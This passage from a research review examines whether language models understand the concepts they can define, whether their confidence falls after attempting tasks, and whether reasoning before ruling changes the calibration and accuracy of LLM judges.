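The reworded questions provide some evidence about whether models would notice their mistakes. The researchers scored consistency as one minus the number of extra answers divided by the number of versions, so a model that gave the same answer to three of four versions and a different one to the fourth would score 0.75. GPT-4o averaged 0.95 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.97. Both seldom changed their answers when the wording changed, so rewording a question would rarely have alerted them to an error.

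### Objections to the potemkin results

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't show that even a person understands a concept, and potemkins (correct definitions without the ability to apply them) are not unique to models. Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. Instead, they give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate. Still, the post's author doubts people would fail as often as the models did.

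This objection matters less for judges than for the theory, because a judge that defines a concept correctly but misclassifies a quarter of the examples is unreliable, however well people would do. The post also calls the doubling a way to inflate the numbers, and gives its own table with the rates halved. But it also halves the generating and editing rates, which the researchers never doubled, so it reports failure rates of about 20% for tasks that models failed 40% of the time.

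The labels for psychological biases are easier to dispute. Three psychologists hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. They judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view was treated as correct. It is hard to tell from one post whether someone is overestimating how much others notice them. Models misclassified 31% to 41% of these examples, compared with 9% to 26.5% in game theory, and some of these errors could be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

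In game theory, a program checked the games that models generated, so disputed labels can't explain the failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all of these tasks for which they had correctly defined the concept. But each model had at most nine attempts, and the constraints were demanding. One task required a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Many people who understand the concept would get that wrong on a first try.

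The objection most relevant to the illusion of explanatory depth is that definitions don't describe mechanisms. Defining a haiku as "a three-line poem with a 5-7-5 syllable structure" doesn't explain how parts cause anything. People show little or no illusion about facts, and a definition can be memorised like a fact. A model might do worse at explaining a real mechanism, and the gap in its understanding would then show in the explanation itself.

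### Tests with causal mechanisms

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* reports two experiments in which a model had to improve a system and explain why each change would work. In one, it chose settings for a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, to make the compiled programs run faster. In the other, it adjusted the training of a neural network.

| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
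|---|---|---|
| Compiler settings | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network training | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler run, the program ran up to 1.3% faster, and the model attributed the speed-up to fewer cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. But the rate of cache misses hardly moved from 22.2%, so the speed-up must have had another cause. Because the explanation was plausible and the result was good, a model in this position would have no obvious sign that its explanation was wrong.

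In the training task, the model had the opposite problem. It correctly worked out that a change of training method had made the network unstable, but when it tried to fix this by limiting the size of the updates, the network's error on new data rose from 0.77 to 1.17. This is closer to the potemkin pattern, because the explanation was right but didn't lead to a useful action.

An explanation counted as correct if the quantity it mentioned changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. The paper puts the uncertainty in each score at 10 to 15 points, and with only two tasks, it can't establish why the results differed. It suggests that the model followed the measurements when it could observe the causes and otherwise fell back on familiar advice. If so, a judge's explanations would be least reliable for mechanisms whose inner workings the debate doesn't describe.

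### Newer models

The models in both 2025 studies are now old. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closest to repeating the potemkin study on newer models, adapting it to the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models on 400 puzzles.

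A model had to write a program to carry out the rule, classify five pairs of grids, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The three American models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, by producing one correct grid. When models had to pass every test, the scores of all five fell by 25 to 52 percentage points, to between 21% and 58%.

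Some of this drop would occur even if a model's errors were unrelated. A model that passed each test 85% of the time would then pass all five on only 44% of puzzles. Beger and colleagues calculate this kind of baseline for each model. Chance also contributes. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Better evidence of a real gap is that models frequently contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a working program. Writing a program is a stricter test of understanding than giving a definition, because the program has to produce the right grid every time, while a definition can pass despite vague wording.

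On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. Two or three colleagues tried each puzzle and at least one solved it, but only in the usual way, so the human success rate on all five tests is unknown. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning time.

Other results suggest that the gap between describing a strategy and carrying it out depends on the model and on how much help it gets. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models described and then chose strategies for businesses competing over where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in about 30% of cases and carried one out in 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition its descriptions and actions were each correct 25.9% of the time. *Scaffolding the Strategist* reports that this closes the gap, but its table still shows a gap of 14.8% for that condition, apparently because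 the correct descriptions and correct actions often came from different cases.

*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, compares questions that need the same knowledge but differ in how much the model must do with that knowledge. None of eight models did better on the most demanding questions than on the middle ones. When the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge, accuracy on the most demanding questions ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised accuracy by another 2.9 to 15.3 points. Many of the remaining errors therefore came from failing to apply the supplied knowledge correctly.

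Reminding a model of the relevant fact can close some of the gap. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked small models what characters in short stories knew or believed and what they would do next. Llama 3.1 8B identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reminding it of the mental state raised this to 63.2%. Worked examples also improved its predictions, but its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

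The reminder result matters for judges because most of the other tests did not let the model see its earlier explanation. Explain-Query-Test withholds it deliberately, and Beger and colleagues started a new conversation for every task. A judge that explains a mechanism and then rules in the same conversation can refer back to what it wrote. If that explanation is correct, the judge might make fewer potemkin errors than these studies suggest.

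### How far this is evidence of overrating

Neither Mancoridis and colleagues nor Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro asked models to rate their own understanding, so neither study measured overrating. Suppose a model defines a concept perfectly, earning an explanation score of 7, but generates correct instances only 60% of the time. On the same 1-to-7 scale, that success rate converts to 1 + 6 × 0.6 = 4.6. The table shows what three possible self-ratings by this model would mean.

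| Self-rated understanding | Compared with its explanation (7) | Compared with its use of the concept (4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Accurate | Overrated by 2.4 |
| 5 | Underrated by 2 | Overrated by 0.4 |
| 4 | Underrated by 3 | Underrated by 0.6 |

A model that bases its rating on how good its explanation looks would probably give itself a 7, and the usual formula would then show no overrating. These studies are therefore better evidence that explanation scores can overstate a model's understanding than that the model overrates itself. The first premise remains plausible but untested.

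The second premise holds up less well. In the potemkin study, models defined most of the concepts correctly, so writing the definition could not have exposed a gap in their understanding. GPT-4o's rhyming error came to light only after it had tried to complete the poem and then been asked directly about two words. If the same is true of mechanisms, a judge that only explains why a floating ice cube leaves the water level unchanged when it melts may learn little about its own understanding. It would learn more from predicting what happens to the level when the melting ice has a steel bolt frozen inside it. The level falls, because the floating ice displaced enough water to support the bolt's weight, while the sunken bolt displaces only its own volume.

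## Whether a model's confidence falls after it has tried

Doing badly at a task does not reliably make a language model less confident. When researchers measured confidence before and after an attempt, it fell for some models and tasks and rose for others. Where it fell, it usually stayed well above the success rate. These results bear on the third premise of the case for making judges explain, that finding a gap lowers the judge's confidence. The evidence is indirect because none of the models had to explain a mechanism. They were identifying sketches, answering questions, repairing software or arguing in debates.

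### Estimating a score before and after a test

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies. In three of the studies, participants estimated their scores before and after answering. In one of these three, they had to identify rough sketches, each drawn in 20 seconds. They practised on five sketches and learned the right answers, then predicted how many of the next 20 they would identify. After guessing all 20 without feedback, they estimated how many they had got right.

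On average over 30 runs, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would identify 10.03 of the 20 sketches. It identified 0.93, and afterwards it estimated that it had identified 14.40.

The other two tasks were quizzes. One had 22 trivia questions about whether a number was above or below a given value, such as whether more than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The other had three rounds of ten questions about an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had the higher average grade. The table shows the sum of the separate estimates for each round. Each quiz had 110 human participants, and each model took it 100 times.

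| Task | Participant | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | −0.23 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | +2.84 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | +4.37 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | −1.46 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | +0.07 |
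| 22 trivia questions | Gemini | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | +1.71 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | +0.95 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | −1.07 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | −1.24 |
| 30 university questions | ChatGPT | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | +0.23 |
| 30 university questions | Gemini | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | +2.49 |
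| 30 university questions | Claude Sonnet | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | +1.32 |
| 30 university questions | Claude Haiku | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | −0.56 |

People lowered their estimates on all three tasks. Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs every time, and ChatGPT either raised its estimate or barely changed it. Haiku lowered its estimate on both quizzes and ended up closer to its real score. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's article from Carnegie Mellon University, therefore goes too far in reporting that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations.

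A lower estimate can be less accurate. On the trivia quiz, people began with an accurate prediction and then lowered it to 9.69, below the 11 they could expect from guessing. Sonnet raised its estimate on the same quiz and came closer to its actual score. Spotting errors may also have had little to do with the fall in Haiku's estimate for the whole quiz, because its confidence in individual trivia answers did not separate the right ones from the wrong ones (its AUROC was 0.48, where 0.5 is chance).

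On the sketches, by contrast, Gemini's confidence in single guesses had an AUROC of 0.74, meaning it was somewhat higher for the few guesses that were right. This figure is imprecise because only about 28 of the 600 guesses were right. But it suggests that a model can have some information about which of its answers are right and still be far off when it estimates how many are.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people adjust their confidence after a task because they remember how it felt, including how slowly an answer came to mind, and that models have no such experience to draw on. They didn't test this directly. A model may have a substitute, since Gemma 3 27B appears to evaluate an answer just after writing it.

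### Confidence in each answer

Newer evidence on single answers is more favourable. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model first had to state its chance of solving a problem without attempting it, after considering how complex the problem was and what might go wrong. It then solved the problem and stated the chance that its answer was right. Kale used 1,800 questions in each of three domains, selected so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total.

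The table gives calibration error, where lower is better, and AUROC, where higher is better. The figures for the open models are averages over all five.

| Model | Domain | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
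| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Open models | Facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Open models | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Open models | Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvements are small, and many are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The clearest exception is Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics. Before the model solved the problems, its confidence predicted which ones it would get right no better than chance. Afterwards, its AUROC was 0.79. A uniform cut in confidence can't change AUROC, so solving the problems must have given the model information about which answers to trust. On logic, the same model's calibration improved while its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70, although a drop of that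 size could be noise.

Kale does not report average confidence, so these figures can't show for certain that confidence fell. They do suggest it. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence it uses, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy:

calibration error = average confidence − share of answers that are right

Both ratings cover the same answers, so accuracy is the same for both. GPT-5.4's improvement on logic, from 0.38 to 0.29, would therefore mean that its average confidence fell by 9 percentage points. This reasoning doesn't work for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on facts, where its average confidence was already close to its accuracy and stayed there.

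*Beyond Calibration* reports average confidence, using the same two kinds of rating. On answers that the models had fabricated, it fell from 83.7% before answering to 75.8% afterwards, which is still high given that all of these answers were wrong. Confidence was higher for fabricated answers than for any other kind of error, both before and after. It was lowest when the model's reasoning had gone wrong, which suggests that confidence partly reflects how hard a problem is for the model to reason through. It seems to be a much worse guide to whether the model has invented a fact.

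Neither result shows that attempting the problem caused the ratings to change. Kale's experiment had no control in which the models were asked twice without attempting the problem in between, and the second request dropped the advice to consider what might go wrong. The open models also had some of the relevant information before they answered. Kale trained a predictor on their internal activity at that stage, using readings from after the answer as the target. On factual questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary probe of the same early activity and 0.756 for a probe of the activity after the answer. Some of the apparent effect of trying may therefore come from information that the model already had but did not express in its first rating.

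### Confidence during software tasks

A model that repairs software gets evidence as it works from the code, test results and error messages. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) expected this evidence to improve models' predictions of their own success. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 software tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and allowed each model up to 70 actions per task, such as opening a file or running a program. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

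Most models' predictions did not improve as expected. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually complete and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so their predictions at first became better at separating the two. Later, as confidence on the failing tasks caught up, the predictions became less informative than they had been at the start. Several Sonnet models recovered much of this loss when the researchers had them reflect on the finished answer. A judge might assess its explanation better after finishing it than while writing it, but this is only an analogy.

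*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that average confidence on other long tasks fell from 77.05% halfway through to 64.99% at the end, which was still about twice the models' success rate of 30.77%. The gap between confidence and success shrank from 46.28 to 34.22 points. These gaps almost exactly match the study's calibration errors of 0.463 and 0.342, so the improvement in average calibration here does reflect lower average confidence.

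### Debaters who become surer of winning

Confidence rose most consistently when models had to argue for a side. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions between pairs of models drawn from a group of ten. Each debate had three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

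| Set-up | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.92% | 77.67% | 83.26% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.08% | 69.07% | 75.20% |
| Two copies, told their odds were 50% | 50.00% | 55.77% | 57.08% |
| Two copies, with bets visible to both | 63.50% | 69.43% | 74.15% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100% and average 50%. One debater's confidence could reasonably rise if its arguments were going well, but in 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with more than 75% confidence. Reading the opponent's arguments made the average error larger.

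Telling the models that their odds were even corrected the average opening bet, but the average still rose to 57.08% during the debates. Some of that increase may have come from unusually low bets moving back towards 50%, since the bets became less spread out as the debates went on. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, opened with an average bet of 36%. Even so, an average of 57% is too high when the debaters are identical.

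This design is a limited test of whether confidence changes after trying, because the models placed their first bet only after the opening speech and never learned who had won. Prasad and Nguyen compare their results with a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep, in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The human debaters' estimates varied much more than the models', which may mean that people paid more attention to the particular debate. The 2007 study covered different debates, so the comparison can't show whether people would also have become more confident from round to round.

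### Why the results differ

Errors are easier to see in some tasks than in others. A worked solution to a mathematics problem may contain a step that doesn't follow or an impossible answer, such as a negative number of apples, but a wrong guess at what a sketch shows may be a single word with nothing in it to check. This could explain why solving the problems made Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence so much more informative on mathematics than on facts.

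Models seem to respond internally to some visible errors. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model Qwen3-8B says its answer is correct than when it says it isn't. When the researchers planted bugs in code, the pattern was weaker in the text after the bug than in the correct version. However, a model may be slower to notice a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding than one planted by someone else.

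A model can fail a task even when the record of its attempt shows no errors. In an example from *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), an AI agent has to order groceries and put the delivery in a calendar. Every request to the shopping and calendar services returned a success message, and the agent reported 90% confidence. But it had left out the delivery slot, so the order defaulted to the same day and the task failed. The paper proposes looking up similar earlier tasks on which the model reported similar confidence, and using the share it completed as the new estimate. This method can correct the model's confidence without finding the mistake in the current record.

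A judge's explanation could fail in the same way. In the ice puzzle, each step of the false account based on the air bubble seems to follow from the last, and the mistake isn't visible in the text. The judge would find a contradiction only by calculating how much water the floating cube displaces.

Models can remain overconfident even after being told that they failed. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs, one after another, which they could accept or decline. The models earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and learned the result of every job they accepted. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. By the ninth job, some models had become less overconfident, but all of them still predicted success more than half the time. A judge that only reads its own explanation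 gets much weaker evidence of failure than these models did.

How researchers ask also matters. Cash and colleagues asked for one total after each set of 10 to 22 answers, while Kale asked about each answer immediately. To give a total, the model must combine many judgments, and Gemini's sketch results suggest that information can be lost when it does. This favours asking a judge about each disputed step of a mechanism over asking how well it understood the whole mechanism.

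Model age seems to explain only part of the difference between these studies. The models that Cash and colleagues tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and Kale's two closed models are from 2026. But Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, also became better calibrated after answering in Kale's experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is among the newer models that became more overconfident during software tasks. Newer models are sometimes much better calibrated. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, GPT-4o matched three short texts to their writers with 25% accuracy and 86% confidence, while the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol had 63% accuracy and 64% confidence. DeepSeek V4, also recent, had 23% accuracy and 88% confidence. Improvement seems to depend on how a company trains its models as well as on their age.

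Unlike a judge, a debater has a reason to look for arguments in its favour. A judge that has already announced a verdict is more like a debater, and might explain the mechanism in a way that defends the verdict. Confidence rose even among debaters who knew that their odds were even, so stating the right probability at the start may not be enough to prevent this. This result is weaker evidence about a judge that explains before choosing a side.

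### Whether models act on their confidence

A fall in confidence affects what happens next only if the model, or someone reading its rating, acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides good evidence that models can do so. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions when given the option. Its confidence, which the researchers had calculated earlier from token probabilities, predicted these decisions far better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or decline.

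The same researchers adjusted the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions when they pushed the signal most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed it most strongly towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for about two-thirds of this difference, and changes in how readily the model declined at a given confidence accounted for about a quarter.

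These results show that confidence can affect decisions, but not that the decisions are good. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. And the researchers left out a Llama model because it had declined only 4% of the time, so the results cover only models that were willing to decline.

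Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models become more cautious when mistakes cost more. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a number of points, λ, that the prompt stated. If c is the model's confidence, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c)λ

so answering is worthwhile only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 points, that means at least 91% confidence. A model with 67% confidence that answers anyway can expect to lose 2.63 points on average.

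The models almost always answered, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when penalties were 10 points or more. But only 25.6% of its decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence and the size of the penalty. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

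The researchers then had a fixed rule make the decisions, using the confidence ratings the models had already reported. This raised GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. The ratings contained useful information that the model had not used, but they were still too high for the rule to avoid a loss.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The causal study shows that confidence influences which questions a model declines when the prompt encourages it to be careful. Wang and colleagues show that models don't work out for themselves how confident they need to be when the stakes change. In the causal study, GPT-4o declined more often when the researchers stated a required level of confidence. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and picked the one that made it decline most often. The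 studies also used different models and questions, so the wording of the prompt may not fully explain the difference.

The results from Barkan and colleagues' programming jobs fall between these two. The models' decisions to accept or decline jobs were roughly rational given the chances of success they reported. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, which was the right proportion, although its stated confidence had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. It had become more cautious but not much better at identifying which jobs it could do.

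Most judges have less freedom than these models, because they have to pick one of two answers. If explaining lowers a judge's confidence from 90% to 60%, the judge will still choose the same answer. The lower confidence can help only if somebody uses it, for example by sending every verdict below 70% to a person. Wang and colleagues' results suggest using a fixed rule to choose which verdicts to send, since a judge told to ask for help when unsure may not do so.

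### Diagnosing a mistake after learning the answer

Models can describe their own mistakes well once they are given the correct answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the teenager's text was the most formal of the three, and DeepSeek V4 attributed it to one of the adults 90% of the time. After being given the correct answer, the model referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model.

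Lee's case study covers only three texts, and its count of references to stereotypes comes from a word search, so it may include uses that were not self-criticism. The models could also see the right answers when they explained their mistakes. A judge explaining a mechanism before its verdict would have to find the error without seeing the right answer.

After giving their explanations, the models didn't judge a new case or rate their confidence again. The study therefore can't show whether DeepSeek V4 would have corrected the mistake, or whether a correct diagnosis would have lowered a model's confidence.

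## Whether explaining first changes a judge's verdicts

When a model judge writes out its reasoning before ruling, its verdicts change, often for the worse. The effect depends on the judge, on whether it scores answers or compares them, and on how researchers read its verdict. Studies of this effect are the closest evidence on the fourth premise of the case for making judges explain, which is that lower confidence improves verdicts. They can test that premise only indirectly, because reasoning usually made the models more confident.

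### How overconfident judges are to begin with

Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. The table shows results for seven of the judges, based on the confidence they gave with their verdicts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error |
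|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 points |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 points |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 points |

GPT-4o's verdicts were right half the time. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence it used, its average confidence was about 89%. Its calibration error was even larger with the other two measures, at 45.1 points for token probabilities and 47.1 for agreement among ten repeated verdicts.

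Accurate judges have less room to be overconfident, which explains part of the pattern. If a judge is right 77% of the time, its confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 23 points. But GPT-4.1's calibration error was 8 points larger than Claude Sonnet 4's, even though the two were almost equally accurate.

Some of these accuracies are suspiciously low, since guessing should be right half the time. This may be because a verdict counted as right only if the judge chose the same answer when the two were shown in reverse order. That rule would lower every judge's accuracy and make judges look more overconfident than they are about a single verdict.

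Judges' calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured the stated confidence of six judges that reasoned before every verdict. The judges' calibration errors ranged from 11 to 26 points on JudgeBench, but from 1 to 8 points on RewardBench, an easier set on which judges are usually right. The judge with the largest error on JudgeBench had the smallest on RewardBench. A judge that is always nearly certain looks well calibrated when the questions are easy, so good calibration on an easy test is weak evidence of good calibration on the hard cases for which researchers designed debate.

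### Scoring answers and comparing them

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared four judges' verdicts when they explained briefly first and when they did not. It used RewardBench and MT-Bench, two sets of pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. The judges either scored answers from 1 to 9, separately or together, or named the better answer.

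A judge that writes "7" has also given some probability to 6, 8 and the other scores. The researchers compared two ways of using these probabilities. One takes only the most probable score, and the other takes the mean, in which each score k counts in proportion to its probability p(k):

mean score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9)

With mean scores, judges did better when they answered directly than when they explained first in 30 of 40 comparisons. These comparisons combine four judges, two ways of scoring and five groups of questions, so they are not independent. The table gives overall accuracy on RewardBench, using mean scores throughout.

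| Judge | Separate scores, reasoning first | Separate scores, direct | Naming the better answer, reasoning first | Naming the better answer, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

The three small judges did worse with reasoning when they scored answers one at a time, but better with it when they had to name the better of two. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts in one step is hard for a small model, so the benefit of working through the comparison outweighs any harm from reasoning. A debate verdict is also a choice between two sides, so the right-hand columns are more relevant here.

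Reasoning made the largest difference for Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging. When asked to pick the better of two answers on MT-Bench, it was 75.4% accurate with reasoning and 33.4% accurate without. This gap is less informative than it looks, because without reasoning the model favoured the worse answer about twice as often as the better one. A preference for the first answer would not explain this, since the researchers showed each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a judge that always favoured the first answer would score about 50%.

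Losing useful reasoning should lower a judge's accuracy towards chance, not well below it. Prometheus's training included examples of written feedback, so a prompt that forbids feedback may have disrupted how it expresses a choice. When the researchers counted only its most probable verdict, removing the reasoning lowered its accuracy much less, from 51.5% to 43.0%.

### How one line of reasoning narrows the scores

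Suppose a judge scores two answers to the puzzle about the melting ice cube without reasoning first. For the correct answer, it gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8. For the wrong one, it gives 80% to 7 and 20% to 8. The answers tie if we compare their most probable scores, which are both 7, but the correct answer has the higher mean, 7.4 against 7.2. If the judge reasons first, it may put 99% on a score of 7 for both answers. Both means are then 7.01, and the judge's slight preference for the correct answer has disappeared.

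Wang and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the judge committing itself to one line of reasoning out of the many it could have written. A standard formula shows what gets lost. If s is the score and z is the line of reasoning, then

Var(s) = E[Var(s | z)] + Var(E[s | z])

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and E is the average. The first term on the right is the doubt that remains after a particular line of reasoning. The second is the disagreement between different lines of reasoning. If half of the reasoning a judge might write leads firmly to a score of 6 and the other half leads firmly to 8, the first term is zero and the second is 1. Someone who sees a single run sees a judge with no doubt at all.

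This is an idealisation, because a judge that answers directly does not work through every line of reasoning and average the results, but the measurements fit it. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, the typical spread of its scores (the standard deviation) was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The scores were more tightly bunched after reasoning in every comparison the researchers report for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

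How much the narrowing reduces accuracy depends on how people use the scores. When judges scored responses separately on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points if the researchers used the mean score, but by only 1.4 if they used the most probable score. A developer who reads only the number the judge writes already discards the spread. Having the judge reason several times and averaging the scores should recover some of the spread, but it takes several times as much computation.

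When a judge explains a mechanism before giving its verdict, a more decisive verdict is weak evidence that it understands the mechanism better. Its uncertainty may have disappeared only because it wrote one explanation of the ice cube instead of another.

### Confidence rises most on wrong answers

Spread and confidence are closely related, since a judge with nearly all its probability on one option counts as very confident. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter. They tested seven models on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. They used one prompt to get only the letter of the answer and another to have the model think step by step, "considering at least three steps", before giving the letter.

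All seven models became more confident and more accurate when they reasoned first. But their confidence increased more on wrong answers than on right ones, so the gain in accuracy doesn't fully justify the increase.

The researchers then looked separately at the questions where a model chose the same option with both prompts. The table gives the calibration errors.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
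|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, reasoning made calibration worse for five models and better for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On questions where a model gave the same answer under both prompts, reasoning made calibration worse for all seven. The model's accuracy on those questions is unchanged, so only its confidence can have changed.

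This explains how GPT-4o's overall calibration improved even though its confidence rose, as every model's did. If it was overconfident throughout, its accuracy must have risen by more than its confidence. Reasoning helped it find better answers but didn't make it more cautious about the rest. Explaining a mechanism first might therefore help a judge like this by improving its answers, rather than by making it humbler, as the fourth premise assumes.

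The results are slightly better on the Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration. The score improved for three of the seven models over all questions, with GPT-4o's falling from 0.28 to 0.22, but it improved for none of them on unchanged answers.

Some of the extra confidence is probably an artefact of measuring confidence by token probabilities, which depend on the text the model has just written. In one example from Fu and colleagues, a model had to choose which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then contradicted this by choosing a slow heartbeat as its answer. The answer was correct, and the model's confidence in it was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning first.

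The measure still has some value. In their other example, the model was 94% confident in a wrong answer after coherent but mistaken reasoning, compared with more than 99% confident after correct reasoning. Stated confidence may behave differently, since in Kale's experiment it usually became slightly better calibrated after a model had solved the problem.

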